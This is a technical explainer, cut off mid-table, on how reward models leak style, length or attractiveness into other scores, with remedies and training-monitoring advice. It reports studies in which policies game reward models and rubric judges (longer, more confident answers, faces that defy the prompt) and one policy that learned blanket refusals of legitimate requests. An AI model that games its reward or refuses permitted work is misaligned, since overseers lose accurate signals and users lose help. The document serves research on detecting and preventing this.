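An accuracy head can leak because raters gave polished answers higher accuracy scores, because polish and accuracy were correlated in the training data, or because the backbone doesn't represent the two separately. A developer can change the labels and examples, train a separate model for each attribute, or correct the scores of a model that already leaks. Every remedy depends on something the developer can measure. The best-tested remedies deal with length, which a program can count. Accuracy is harder to measure because someone has to check it.

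### Changing the labels and examples

If the leak comes from the raters, the direct remedy is to collect better accuracy ratings, for example by having raters score accuracy in a separate pass or by showing them only a plain list of claims. Fact-checking a sample of answers is enough to show that the old ratings contain a halo effect, but removing it requires re-rating every answer used to train the accuracy head, which is the main expense.

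Better labels don't help if fluent answers in the training set are usually right, because fluency is then real evidence of accuracy. In the earlier example, where fluency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.6, the best accuracy head put a weight of 0.37 on fluency. A developer can lower that weight by adding answers that are fluent but wrong, or awkward but right. If a quarter of the training answers come from a set where the correlation is −0.6, the overall correlation is 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the weight on fluency falls to 0.16. If half do, the correlation and the weight are both zero.

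The new head predicts accuracy less well on ordinary answers, because fluency still helps to predict accuracy there. A developer who tests the head only on ordinary held-out answers will conclude that the remedy made it worse overall.

Srivastava and colleagues tested training pairs of this kind on single-score reward models, using a method they call Crome. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote answers from UltraFeedback to make each one better or worse on a single quality, such as factuality, which gave pairs with a known winner. Other pairs taught the model what to ignore. For these, the researchers put two answers under an unrelated question and labelled them a tie, since neither answered it. The loss on a tie is

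−½·[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

With Gemma-2-9B as the backbone, Crome raised a Bradley-Terry model's RewardBench average from 79.1 to 85.5. The safety score rose most, from 69.3 to 84.1, while the score for ordinary chat fell by one point. RRM, an earlier augmentation method, scored higher than Crome on the harder chat comparisons (69.2 against 65.8). In best-of-32 selection, GPT-4 rated Crome's choice above the baseline's in 44.8% of cases and below it in 21.9%, with ties in the rest.

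An accuracy head would need different ties, because an unrelated question makes two answers equally irrelevant but not equally accurate. The developer would instead tie the accuracy scores of two answers that state the same facts in different prose. Srivastava and colleagues tried something similar, rewriting the worse answer in a pair so that its content matched the better one. This version of Crome did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models with changes that preserve meaning. But the rewrites didn't always match the content exactly, and a tie between answers with different facts trains a head to ignore the difference, so someone has to check the pairs, as with the edits used for testing.

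Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, avoid that danger by never giving the edited answers a label. They use simple rules to remove formatting, verbosity or a distinctive tone from the chosen answer in each preference pair. As training proceeds, they measure how far this changes the model's margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The original pair then counts towards the loss with weight

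max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the preference reverses. If the edit changes the margin by 0.4 without reversing it, the pair has a weight of 0.6.

The method improved accuracy on the hard pairings in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a single-score model built on Qwen3-4B, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one built on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the easy pairings barely changed. These gains are useful, but guessing would also score 50%, so the smaller model only stopped preferring the wrong answer. The developer also has to rescore the edited answers throughout training. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5% on the hard pairings, worse than with no correction.

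Image models allow a cleaner kind of counterexample. A normal preference pair has one prompt and two images, which usually differ in beauty as well as in how well they fit the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, also train on pairs with one image and two prompts, such as "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Write the score as

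r(image, prompt) = g(image) + t(image, prompt)

where g is the image's average score over all prompts and t is the part that depends on the match. When the image is the same on both sides, g cancels from the difference between the scores, so beauty can't help the model to lower its loss.

Su and colleagues made about 37,000 of these pairs from existing visual-question datasets, without new annotation, and mixed them with about 120,000 ordinary pairs. They tested the resulting single-score model on GenEval, which checks whether images contain the right objects, colours, positions and counts. When it chose the best of 50 images from the generator FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% of its choices were correct, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model. It predicted human preferences about as well as the best existing models. However, g cancels only in the new pairs. The model still learns from the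 ordinary pairs to reward attractive images, and its final score still includes g, so an attractive image can outscore a more faithful one.

Some text answers allow the same design. "It happened in 1989" is right as an answer to "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and wrong as an answer to "When was the Berlin Wall built?", so accuracy changes while the prose stays the same. The developer doesn't have to rewrite anything, but the method works only for answers whose accuracy depends on the question.

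### Training a separate model for each attribute

When heads share a backbone that is still being trained, a correction to the clarity score can change the features that the accuracy head uses. A developer can prevent this by training a separate reward model for each attribute. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) described an early example, Fine-Grained RLHF, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators marked the errors in answers written from supplied passages, and the researchers trained three small models on these marks. The first detected irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, the second detected false or unverifiable sentences, and the third scored the completeness of the whole answer.

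Human annotators found fewer factual errors in the answers of a policy trained on all three reward models than in those of one trained on a single preference score. For overall quality, they preferred the first policy's answers in 30.5% of cases and the second's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The extra models added only about 1% to the training time, but they were very small by current standards. Five separate models with eight billion parameters each need about five times the memory and computation of one such model with five heads.

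Training separate models doesn't correct biased labels. If raters gave fluent answers extra marks for accuracy, a separate accuracy model will learn to do the same. Wu and colleagues' labels were linked for a different reason. Their annotators checked for factual errors only in text they hadn't already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, so a sentence with no marked factual error might not have been checked. The researchers left unchecked sentences out of the factuality model's training. They could identify these sentences because they had written the annotation rule, but nobody knows which ratings a halo effect changed.

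A separate accuracy model still takes the prose as input, so it can learn the correlation between fluency and accuracy. Using separate models removes only the interference between heads during training. Fitting the heads on a frozen backbone removes it too, with much less compute, but works only if the backbone's features are good enough.

Scores from separate models can still affect each other through the policy. When Wu and colleagues dropped the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Its answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens on average, and their completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74. The score rose because the answers had changed, but from the scores alone this could be mistaken for leakage between relevance and completeness.

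A more useful advantage of separate models is that each can have its own input. Wu and colleagues gave the source passages to the factuality model but not to the relevance model. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes a video generator trained with separate rewards for visual quality, motion quality and fit with the prompt. The visual-quality reward combines two scores from HPSv3, an image reward model whose score normally reflects both the image's appearance and its fit with the prompt. One score uses the same prompt, "A high-quality image", for every video, so the user's request can't affect it. The other uses the video's caption, so the combined reward still depends partly on fit with the prompt. The motion model is trained on grayscale video, which rules out colour as a cue. The fixed prompt and the grayscale video each keep a source of leakage out of a score, as does VideoReward's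 placement of visual tokens before the prompt. This works only when a model can judge the attribute without the hidden information.

*ReWorld* (2026), which concerns video for robotics, keeps a single reward model but reads different attributes from different levels of its features, so that physical plausibility and high-level meaning don't depend on the same summary. This should require less compute than separate models, but the levels aren't independent, because higher-level features build on lower-level ones in the same network.

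### Subtracting length from the scores

A developer who can't retrain the model can still adjust its scores. Wang and colleagues do this in ArmoRM, where most of the 19 scores rise with the verbosity score. The small network that combines them can't cancel this out, since its weights can't be negative. So before combining the scores, they replace each one with

r_i' = r_i − λ_i·r_verbose

and choose λ_i so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. They use Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, but the ordinary correlation makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

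Suppose the correctness and verbosity scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The covariance of the adjusted score with verbosity is 0.6 − λ, which is zero when λ = 0.6. The variance of the adjusted score is then

1 + λ² − 2·λ·0.6 = 1 + 0.36 − 0.72 = 0.64

so the correction removes 36% of the variation in the correctness score. Whether that is an improvement depends on where the correlation came from.

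In one case, correctness a and verbosity v are unrelated in the answers, but the head returns 0.8a + 0.6v. The correction leaves 0.8a, which is what the developer wants. In another case, longer answers really are more correct, and the head returns a, with no leakage. The correction changes this to a − 0.6v, so padding an answer without changing its facts now lowers its correctness score. This removes some real quality from the score and creates a leak in the opposite direction, and the score's correlation with real correctness falls from 1 to 0.8. Before the correction, the score's correlation with verbosity is 0.6 in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the reference dataset which case applies.

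The correction may also fail on other data. If λ stays at 0.6 but the original scores correlate with verbosity at only 0.2 on new answers, the adjusted scores correlate with it at −0.38. If the original correlation is 0.8, the adjusted one is 0.32. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, so a value of λ chosen at the start may soon be wrong.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Bias After Another* that a correction based on answers to many prompts may not work for choosing between answers to one prompt. Suppose prompts that need long answers also tend to get high-scoring ones, but length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting verbosity removes the overall correlation, but it makes best-of-n selection favour short answers, because best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt.

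Controlled edits offer a better way to choose λ. In the invented table of effects, polishing an answer raised the accuracy score by 0.75 standard deviations and the clarity score by 1.60. Setting λ to 0.75/1.60 = 0.47 and subtracting that multiple of the clarity score cancels the average effect of polish on the accuracy score while keeping the real correlation between accuracy and polish. Correcting a wrong date then raises the accuracy score by 1.25 − 0.47 × 0.10 = 1.20, almost as much as before. But polish raised the scores of wrong answers more than those of accurate ones in that example, so a single λ would correct too little for some answers and too much for others. None of these studies tested this way of choosing λ.

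### Training a length head and discarding it

*ODIN* (2024) builds the correction into training. The method starts from a normal set of preference pairs and works as follows:

1. Put two linear heads on one backbone, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Train their sum to predict the preferences with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The length head can then account for annotators' liking for long answers, so the quality head doesn't have to.
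2. Add a correlation loss, |corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L), where L is the number of tokens in each response. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one.
3. Add an orthogonality loss, |w_Q·w_L|, which pushes the two heads' weights towards being perpendicular. Fix the size of the weights, because otherwise the model could satisfy both added losses by shrinking the quality head to zero.
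4. Discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

In a test on Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, with about 22,000 training examples, ODIN reduced the quality score's correlation with length to −0.03. The score's accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. On pairs where annotators had preferred the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. Most of that gain came from the correlation loss, since accuracy was 44.8% without the orthogonality loss.

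ODIN's quality head still favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did, although its scores had almost no correlation with length overall. Annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Based on the accuracies for each kind of pair, the ordinary reward model chose the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN's quality head about 73%. This may be the mismatch that Fein and colleagues describe, since the correlation loss uses batches of responses to different prompts, while each test pair has a single prompt.

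The policies still improved. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original Vicuna model, and the researchers plotted the results against average length so that a policy couldn't look better just by writing more. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies beat the best policies trained on the ordinary reward model, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm called ReMax, even though the ordinary model's policies had more tuning and an explicit length penalty. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers when average lengths were similar.

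Zhang and colleagues later tested ODIN, which has separate quality and length heads, on unfamiliar prompts, and its gold score fell during reinforcement learning. They conclude that correcting for length alone doesn't prevent reward hacking. A policy that can't raise its reward by writing more can still exploit other errors in the reward model. But their gold model was an ordinary preference model and may also have favored longer responses, which would bias the results against ODIN.

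ODIN would be harder to apply to accuracy and polish than to length. Its correlation loss needs the length of every response in every batch, which a program can count easily and without error. Removing polish from an accuracy head would require a polish rating for every response, and those ratings may have a halo effect too. Suppose accuracy a and polish p are unrelated, but raters give accurate answers extra credit for polish, so that the polish rating is p + 0.5a. The only combinations of a and p uncorrelated with this rating are multiples of a − 0.5p, so training would push the accuracy head towards penalising polish. Accuracy is even harder to measure than polish, since a developer who could score it as easily as length wouldn't need an accuracy head.

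### Removing a direction from the features

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model by changing its features, and they need only a set of contrasting examples. To find the direction for uncertainty, they take answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure" and the same answers stated directly. They average the final features of each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. They then remove part of each response's features f along that direction:

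f' = f − α·(p·f)·p

where α sets the strength and is usually 1. For a linear head with weights w, this has the same effect as replacing the weights with w − α·(w·p)·p. In a multi-head model, a developer could therefore remove polish from the accuracy head and leave the clarity head alone.

Removing an unwanted attribute's direction from a head's weights also weakens the head's response to the attribute it should score, and the loss is larger when the two attributes overlap more in the features. Suppose accuracy moves the features by (1, 0), polish moves them by (0.6, 0.8), and the accuracy head has weights (1, 0). Polish then raises the accuracy score by 0.6. Removing the polish direction changes the weights to (0.64, −0.48), which eliminates the effect of polish but also cuts the effect of accuracy from 1 to 0.64. If both attributes moved the features in the same direction, the correction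 would eliminate the effect of accuracy too.

Fein and colleagues tested the method on five single-score reward models, including some of the best on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. It reduced three kinds of bias:

- **Length.** An older model preferred verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being long. The correction narrowed the gap in both cases.
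- **Uncertainty.** All five models preferred wrong answers stated directly to the same wrong answers with a hedge. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in every model.
- **Position.** The models favoured answers in certain places in a list. The correction clearly reduced this in three of them.

Two biases remained. The first was agreement with the user. On questions they otherwise got right, reward models preferred the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. A linear correction couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. The second was a bias for or against the style of particular language models. The average correlation between reward and style was about 0.1, but for some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4. Fein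 and colleagues attribute both failures to overlap between the bias and useful information in the features.

Correcting for length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, and correcting for uncertainty left it unchanged. The researchers describe all the corrections as no worse than the original, but they allowed a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the top five models on the leaderboard. The strength of the correction also needs tuning. The researchers measured the correlation between the statement of confidence each model preferred and whether its chosen answer was correct. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

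The length correction also worked among answers to the same prompt, where corrections based on pooled data can fail. When the models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues didn't train policies on the corrected scores, so it isn't known whether the correction would still work during policy training, which can exploit new errors in the scores.

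### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends on the results of the earlier tests. After any change, the developer should repeat the controlled edits with new answers and check that the accuracy score responds less to polish and still responds to facts.

| Symptom | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raters give fluent answers higher accuracy marks than a fact-check supports | Rate accuracy again, with sources or from a plain list of claims | Checking every answer used for training |
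| The labels are sound, but polished answers in the training data are usually accurate | Add checked pairs in which polish and accuracy disagree | Writing and checking the pairs, and lower accuracy on ordinary test data |
| The accuracy head leaks more when the heads train the backbone together | Freeze the backbone, or train a separate model for each attribute | Weaker features, or several times the computation |
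| A visual-quality score changes when only the prompt changes | Hide the prompt from that score | Possible only if the attribute can be judged without it |
| Scores rise when an answer gets longer but its facts stay the same | Train a length head and discard it, or subtract verbosity | Possible penalties for answers that need to be long, while other leaks remain |
| A finished model leaks and the developer can't retrain it | Remove the direction found from controlled edits | Some loss of sensitivity to accuracy, and tuning for each model |
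| Removing the direction also removes much of the response to facts | Try a larger head, then retrain the backbone with counterexamples | More checked answers and a new round of training |

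## What a policy learns from a reward model that leaks

A leak with a small measured effect can account for most of what a policy learns, because best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning both search for high scores. The damage depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

### Why selection magnifies a leak

Suppose an accuracy head returns a + 0.5p, where a is an answer's real accuracy and p is its polish. Across a policy's answers to a question, a and p are independent and normally distributed. The developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest accuracy score. On average, the highest of 16 values from a normal distribution is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

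If accuracy and polish have standard deviations σ_a and σ_p, the variance of the score is σ_a² + 0.25σ_p². Each quality's share of the winner's lead equals its share of this variance. The table compares a policy whose answers vary equally in both with one whose answers vary much less in accuracy.

| | σ_a = 1, σ_p = 1 | σ_a = 0.3, σ_p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the accuracy score | 1.97 | 1.03 |
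| Part due to accuracy | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| Part due to polish | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Polish's share | 20% | 74% |

The head gives polish half the weight of accuracy in both columns. But when accuracy varies by only 0.3, most of the gain in the head's score comes from polish. Choosing by real accuracy would have raised accuracy by 0.53, so the leak loses about half of the available improvement.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives the same split. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β). With normal distributions, this raises average accuracy by σ_a²/β and average polish by 0.5σ_p²/β. If σ_a = 0.3, σ_p = 1 and β = 0.5, accuracy rises by 0.18 and polish by 1. The policy therefore moves towards whatever it can change more easily. For a language model, that is usually style, because it can add headings and confident phrasing to any answer but can't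 supply an obscure date it never learned.

Accuracy still rises in both columns of the table. It can fall if accuracy and polish conflict, for example because more elaborate answers make more claims that could be wrong. If σ_a is 0.3 and the correlation between accuracy and polish is −0.8, best-of-16 selection raises the accuracy score by 0.56 while lowering real accuracy by 0.17. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reserves the term reward hacking for cases like this, where training increasingly exploits a judge's biases and true quality stays flat or falls. A leak can waste much of a training run without meeting that definition.

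### From raters to generated faces

The most complete evidence of a bias passing from raters to a generator comes from images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* begins with 47 people who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The researchers told them that every face was AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some ranked the images by fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, they rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

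The researchers compared only the two photographs in each set, to rule out differences between real and generated images. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked about fidelity (p = 0.0018), and this tendency was stronger when they were asked for aesthetic preference. This looks like a halo effect, but there are other explanations. Good lighting can improve both a photograph and the face in it, and people may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just ranked it highly.

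The researchers then simulated a leaderboard using Elo, the chess rating system that image leaderboards also use. They matched generated faces with an average attractiveness of 67.9 against real ones with an average of 34.1. Over 10,000 simulations, the generated faces finished 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, at 63.5 against 53.7, they led by only 12 points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller, so the two leads aren't directly comparable. The researchers say the simulations illustrate a possible weakness of leaderboards and don't measure existing ones.

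The researchers then took 100 photographs of faces and edited 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, one at a time and at four strengths each. They scored the 16,000 images with five reward models trained on human preferences. Most of these models give one overall score. MPS was trained on preferences along several dimensions, but the study reports a single score for it too.

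In four of the five preference models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. In ImageReward, whose annotators were told to consider fidelity, fit with the prompt and harmlessness, the correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes correlated more strongly. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for either of two scorers not trained on human preferences. One of these was CLIP, the base for several of the preference models, so the bias probably came from the preference training.

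An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also have changed its age or the image quality. But HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two sets of unedited photographs.

In the final step, the researchers fine-tuned one generator on the reward model HPSv2.1 and another on the reward model PickScore. The generated faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. The researchers measured attractiveness with a separate model trained on people's ratings of photographs, to avoid judging the generators by the score they were maximising.

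They also tried ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise from which a generator makes each image and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". Without ReNO, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt, and its faces had an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 ReNO steps towards a higher HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt into account, so its score should have fallen as the faces stopped matching the prompt, but it rose for both generators.

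Optimising HPSv2.1's score was enough to make a policy produce the opposite of what was explicitly requested, even though the score's correlation with attractiveness was only 0.10 to 0.29 among ordinary images from five generators. A developer might reasonably have ignored correlations that small.

The study explored two remedies. Asking raters about fidelity reduced the bias at its source but didn't remove it. The other remedy adjusts finished scores by adding a multiple of predicted attractiveness and a constant:

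adjusted score = S + β_0·A + β_1

where S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness. The researchers chose β_0 and β_1 to make A and the adjusted score as independent as possible while changing the scores little. Fitted on 1,000 images from each generator and tested on 9,000 others, the correction reduced HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across all generators and reward models, the remaining correlations were 0.11 or less.

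Like subtracting verbosity from a correctness score, this adjustment may fail once the generator changes. The tests used only finished images and did not optimise a generator on the adjusted score. The test prompts didn't mention attractiveness either. If a user asks for an attractive face, the score should depend on attractiveness, and the adjustment would remove that dependence.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also used ReNO with single-score reward models and found other unwanted changes. After images of Black people were optimised with ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of them as white, although the prompts didn't mention race. Optimising for PickScore increased sexualised content, on average 2.7 times as much for women as for men. ImageReward had the weakest preference for attractive faces in the other study but one of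 the strongest effects on race here. A reward model that passes a test for one leak can therefore still have another serious one.

### Adding a different reward

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on preference scores makes generated images match their prompts better. The measure breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions, which a model that reads images answers. If the prompt asks for two red cups on a blue table and the image has no cups, every question about the cups' colour or position counts as a failure.

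Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered faithfulness by about 14%. HPSv3 was trained on annotations that covered both appearance and faithfulness, so including an attribute in an overall preference doesn't guarantee that a policy will improve on it. Training a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, on PickScore lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Training FLUX on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

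Using more preference rewards didn't help. When Ban and colleagues trained both generators on a combination of four, an AI judge preferred the resulting Stable Diffusion model to the original in only 38.2% of comparisons, and the resulting FLUX model in 51.0%. They attribute this to a bias towards attractive images that all four rewards share. Averaging reward models can't remove a bias they share, just as averaging raters' scores can't remove a shared halo effect.

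On FLUX, combining PickScore with the faithfulness checklist raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. The method generates several images per prompt and standardises each reward within the group before adding them. Suppose the preference score has a standard deviation of 1 within a group and the faithfulness score has one of 0.1. If they are independent and the developer adds the raw scores, preference supplies 99% of the variance and the policy gains little reward from becoming more faithful. After standardising, each supplies half. Standardising can't correct a leak inside an accuracy score, because the developer has no separate measure of how much of that score is due to polish.

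The faithfulness gain was measured with the same checklist that served as a reward, so it could partly reflect errors that the policy learned to exploit. A human study of 1,899 comparisons gives some reassurance, since people preferred the combined method's images to those of six alternatives 64.1% of the time. Against the original Stable Diffusion model, the figure was 55.9%.

Meituan's developers used a similar remedy for video. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*, training on HPSv3 alone made videos more static. HPSv3 scores each frame separately, so it can't reward convincing movement, and a still scene may be an easy way to keep every frame sharp. Adding a motion-quality reward counteracted this, and the policy still benefited from HPSv3's higher scores for better-looking frames.

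The report concludes that several rewards restrain one another and make hacking less likely. Its evidence is example videos and curves showing that the training rewards rose, which doesn't establish how much hacking remained. The motion reward helped because it penalised the shortcut that HPSv3 encouraged. If two text rewards both rise with polish, combining them doesn't penalise the policy for adding more.

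### A case where separate heads helped

*Pragma-VL* provides the best evidence that a multi-head reward model can produce a better policy. The researchers trained policies based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three versions of the paper's reward model: one with heads trained in parallel, one with attribute heads frozen before it learned to combine them (the sequential version), and one with a single head.

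The table gives percentages. Helpfulness and harmlessness are win rates against the starting model on one safety benchmark. The last two columns come from another benchmark, SIUO, where answers should be both safe and useful.

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Successful attacks | Useful answers | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50 | 50 | 49 | 92 | 39 |
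| Parallel heads | 63 | 68 | 32 | 95 | 63 |
| Sequential heads | 51 | 53 | 48 | 96 | 39 |
| Single head | 14 | 29 | 37 | 47 | 42 |

The policy trained on the single-head model learned to give formulaic refusals to both dangerous and legitimate requests. Refusing everything helps a model resist attacks, which explains why the policy did better than the starting model on attack resistance while losing half of its useful answers. The single-head model seems to have overvalued refusals, and this probably didn't come from the labels. GPT-4o, which wrote them, was told to score an unexplained refusal −1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, on scales from −2 to 2. For a harmless question, only helpfulness counted, so an unexplained refusal was marked down.

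The comparison with sequential heads is harder to interpret. The parallel row matches the results for the complete *Pragma-VL* method, which gives the policy extra training on visual risks before reinforcement learning. That extra training alone brought the win rates to 59% and 66%, well above the sequential policy's final figures. Either reinforcement learning with the sequential reward model undid some of this progress, or the sequential policy never had the extra training, in which case the comparison is unfair. Skipping the extra training can't explain the single-head policy's collapse, since that policy finished far below even the starting model, which hadn't had it either.

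These results also don't show that the parallel heads leaked less. The policy maximised the weighted total rather than the separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The total may have been better simply because the model had more informative labels. GPT-4o also judged the finished policies, so a bias in its labels could have improved the results.

### Tests in text

The most relevant test would train a text policy against a multi-head model and check whether the policy's accuracy score rises while its independently checked accuracy does not. No such test seems to have been published. Evaluations of the policies trained with ODIN and with Zhang and colleagues' joint model measured overall quality, and Llama 2's assertiveness is only suggestive evidence. Wu and colleagues had people check facts and found fewer errors, but they used separate reward models.

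One attempt to build an accuracy head for training a policy failed before anyone used it. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a model meant to predict a response's factuality from its text and retrieved evidence. The best version was right 75% of the time on its training data but only 45% of the time on test data. If a policy were trained on a head this weak, qualities other than accuracy could easily influence it.

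The closest substitutes use an AI judge that checks a response against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. They then assessed the responses with a panel of three stronger models from different companies.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. Most of the errors look more like careless reading than a halo effect. For example, the judge accepted responses that met only half of a two-part criterion or mentioned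 the right topic without making the required claim.

Even the policy trained with the stronger judge got worse in important ways. When using the rubric, the panel preferred the policy's medical responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

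Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were responsible. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should contain, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or other undesirable content. The policy wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. This problem differs from leakage, because the reward never measured accuracy properly. The fall in factual correctness also calls for some caution, because the panel members are AI judges too and may have rated a response's facts lower because they disliked its bloat. A longer response can also contain more false claims without a higher proportion of them.

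*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a sharper reversal in medical advice. After training, Qwen3-4B's score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When told that a baby had a fever, it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The same AI judge gave both scores, so the difference came from the criteria.

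The explanation is the same as in the best-of-16 example. The policy earns the same reward for each criterion of equal weight, however hard it is to meet, and reminding someone to drink water is much easier than deciding whether they need an ambulance. Before training, the researchers confirmed this incentive with controlled edits. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by about one point. Anyone with a multi-head model can run the same check on the weighted total, and it takes far fewer resources than a failed training run.

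The researchers then grouped related criteria, gave credit only when a response met every criterion in a group, and added conditions that cancelled the credit. The physicians' score rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage varied by subject. On writing tasks, two AI judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on the ordinary reward to the untrained model.

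Rewarding factuality directly creates another shortcut, because a policy can score higher by saying less. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) replicated one such method and found that the share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points for biographies and 2.8 points for general questions, while the amount of detail fell. These gains were about a tenth of the original ones, though the replication ran for only 11% as many training steps. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a policy's explanations stayed plausible and well structured while their factuality did not improve and may have declined.

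### What to monitor during training

Accuracy, measured without the reward model, is the most important thing to monitor. At regular intervals, the developer can generate answers to a fixed set of questions and have someone check a plain list of the answers' claims against reliable sources. It is useful to track both the number of claims and the share that are correct, because a policy can raise that share by leaving things out.

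Small samples will miss a gradual decline. A developer needs about 290 answers at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 70%, and about 1,100 at each to detect a drop to 75%. Using the same questions at both checkpoints should reduce these numbers.

An AI judge is cheaper and can run more often. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The warning sign is a training score that keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls. According to the paper, a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide this divergence, because it shifts that judge's whole curve by a constant.

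Unlike a fixed bias, a leak has a growing effect as the policy changes its style. Suppose the training score is a + 0.5p and the stronger judge's score is a + 0.3p, where a is accuracy and p is polish. If polish rises by 1 while accuracy falls by 0.2, both scores still rise, by 0.3 and 0.1. A second judge can therefore reduce the number of human fact-checks but shouldn't replace them.

Each head also needs its own outside measure. The fact-check can measure accuracy, and a token count can measure verbosity. For clarity, the developer can use ratings from readers who score nothing else. These measures shouldn't come from the reward model's own heads, as they did when Zhang and colleagues tracked their policy, or from the model that wrote the labels, as in *Pragma-VL*.

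The developer can then compare equally accurate answers from different stages of training. Suppose answers with 90% of their claims correct had an average accuracy score of 3.1 at the start of training and 3.6 later. Something other than accuracy has raised the score by half a point, and the developer can use controlled edits on recent answers to find out what it is.

Changes in the correlation between heads can give an early hint, but they are easy to misread. The earlier example had an accuracy head that scores a + 0.5p. Here we add a clarity head that scores p and keep accuracy and polish independent. The table shows how the correlation between the two scores depends on the policy.

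| The policy's answers | σ_a | σ_p | Correlation between heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary equally in accuracy and polish | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
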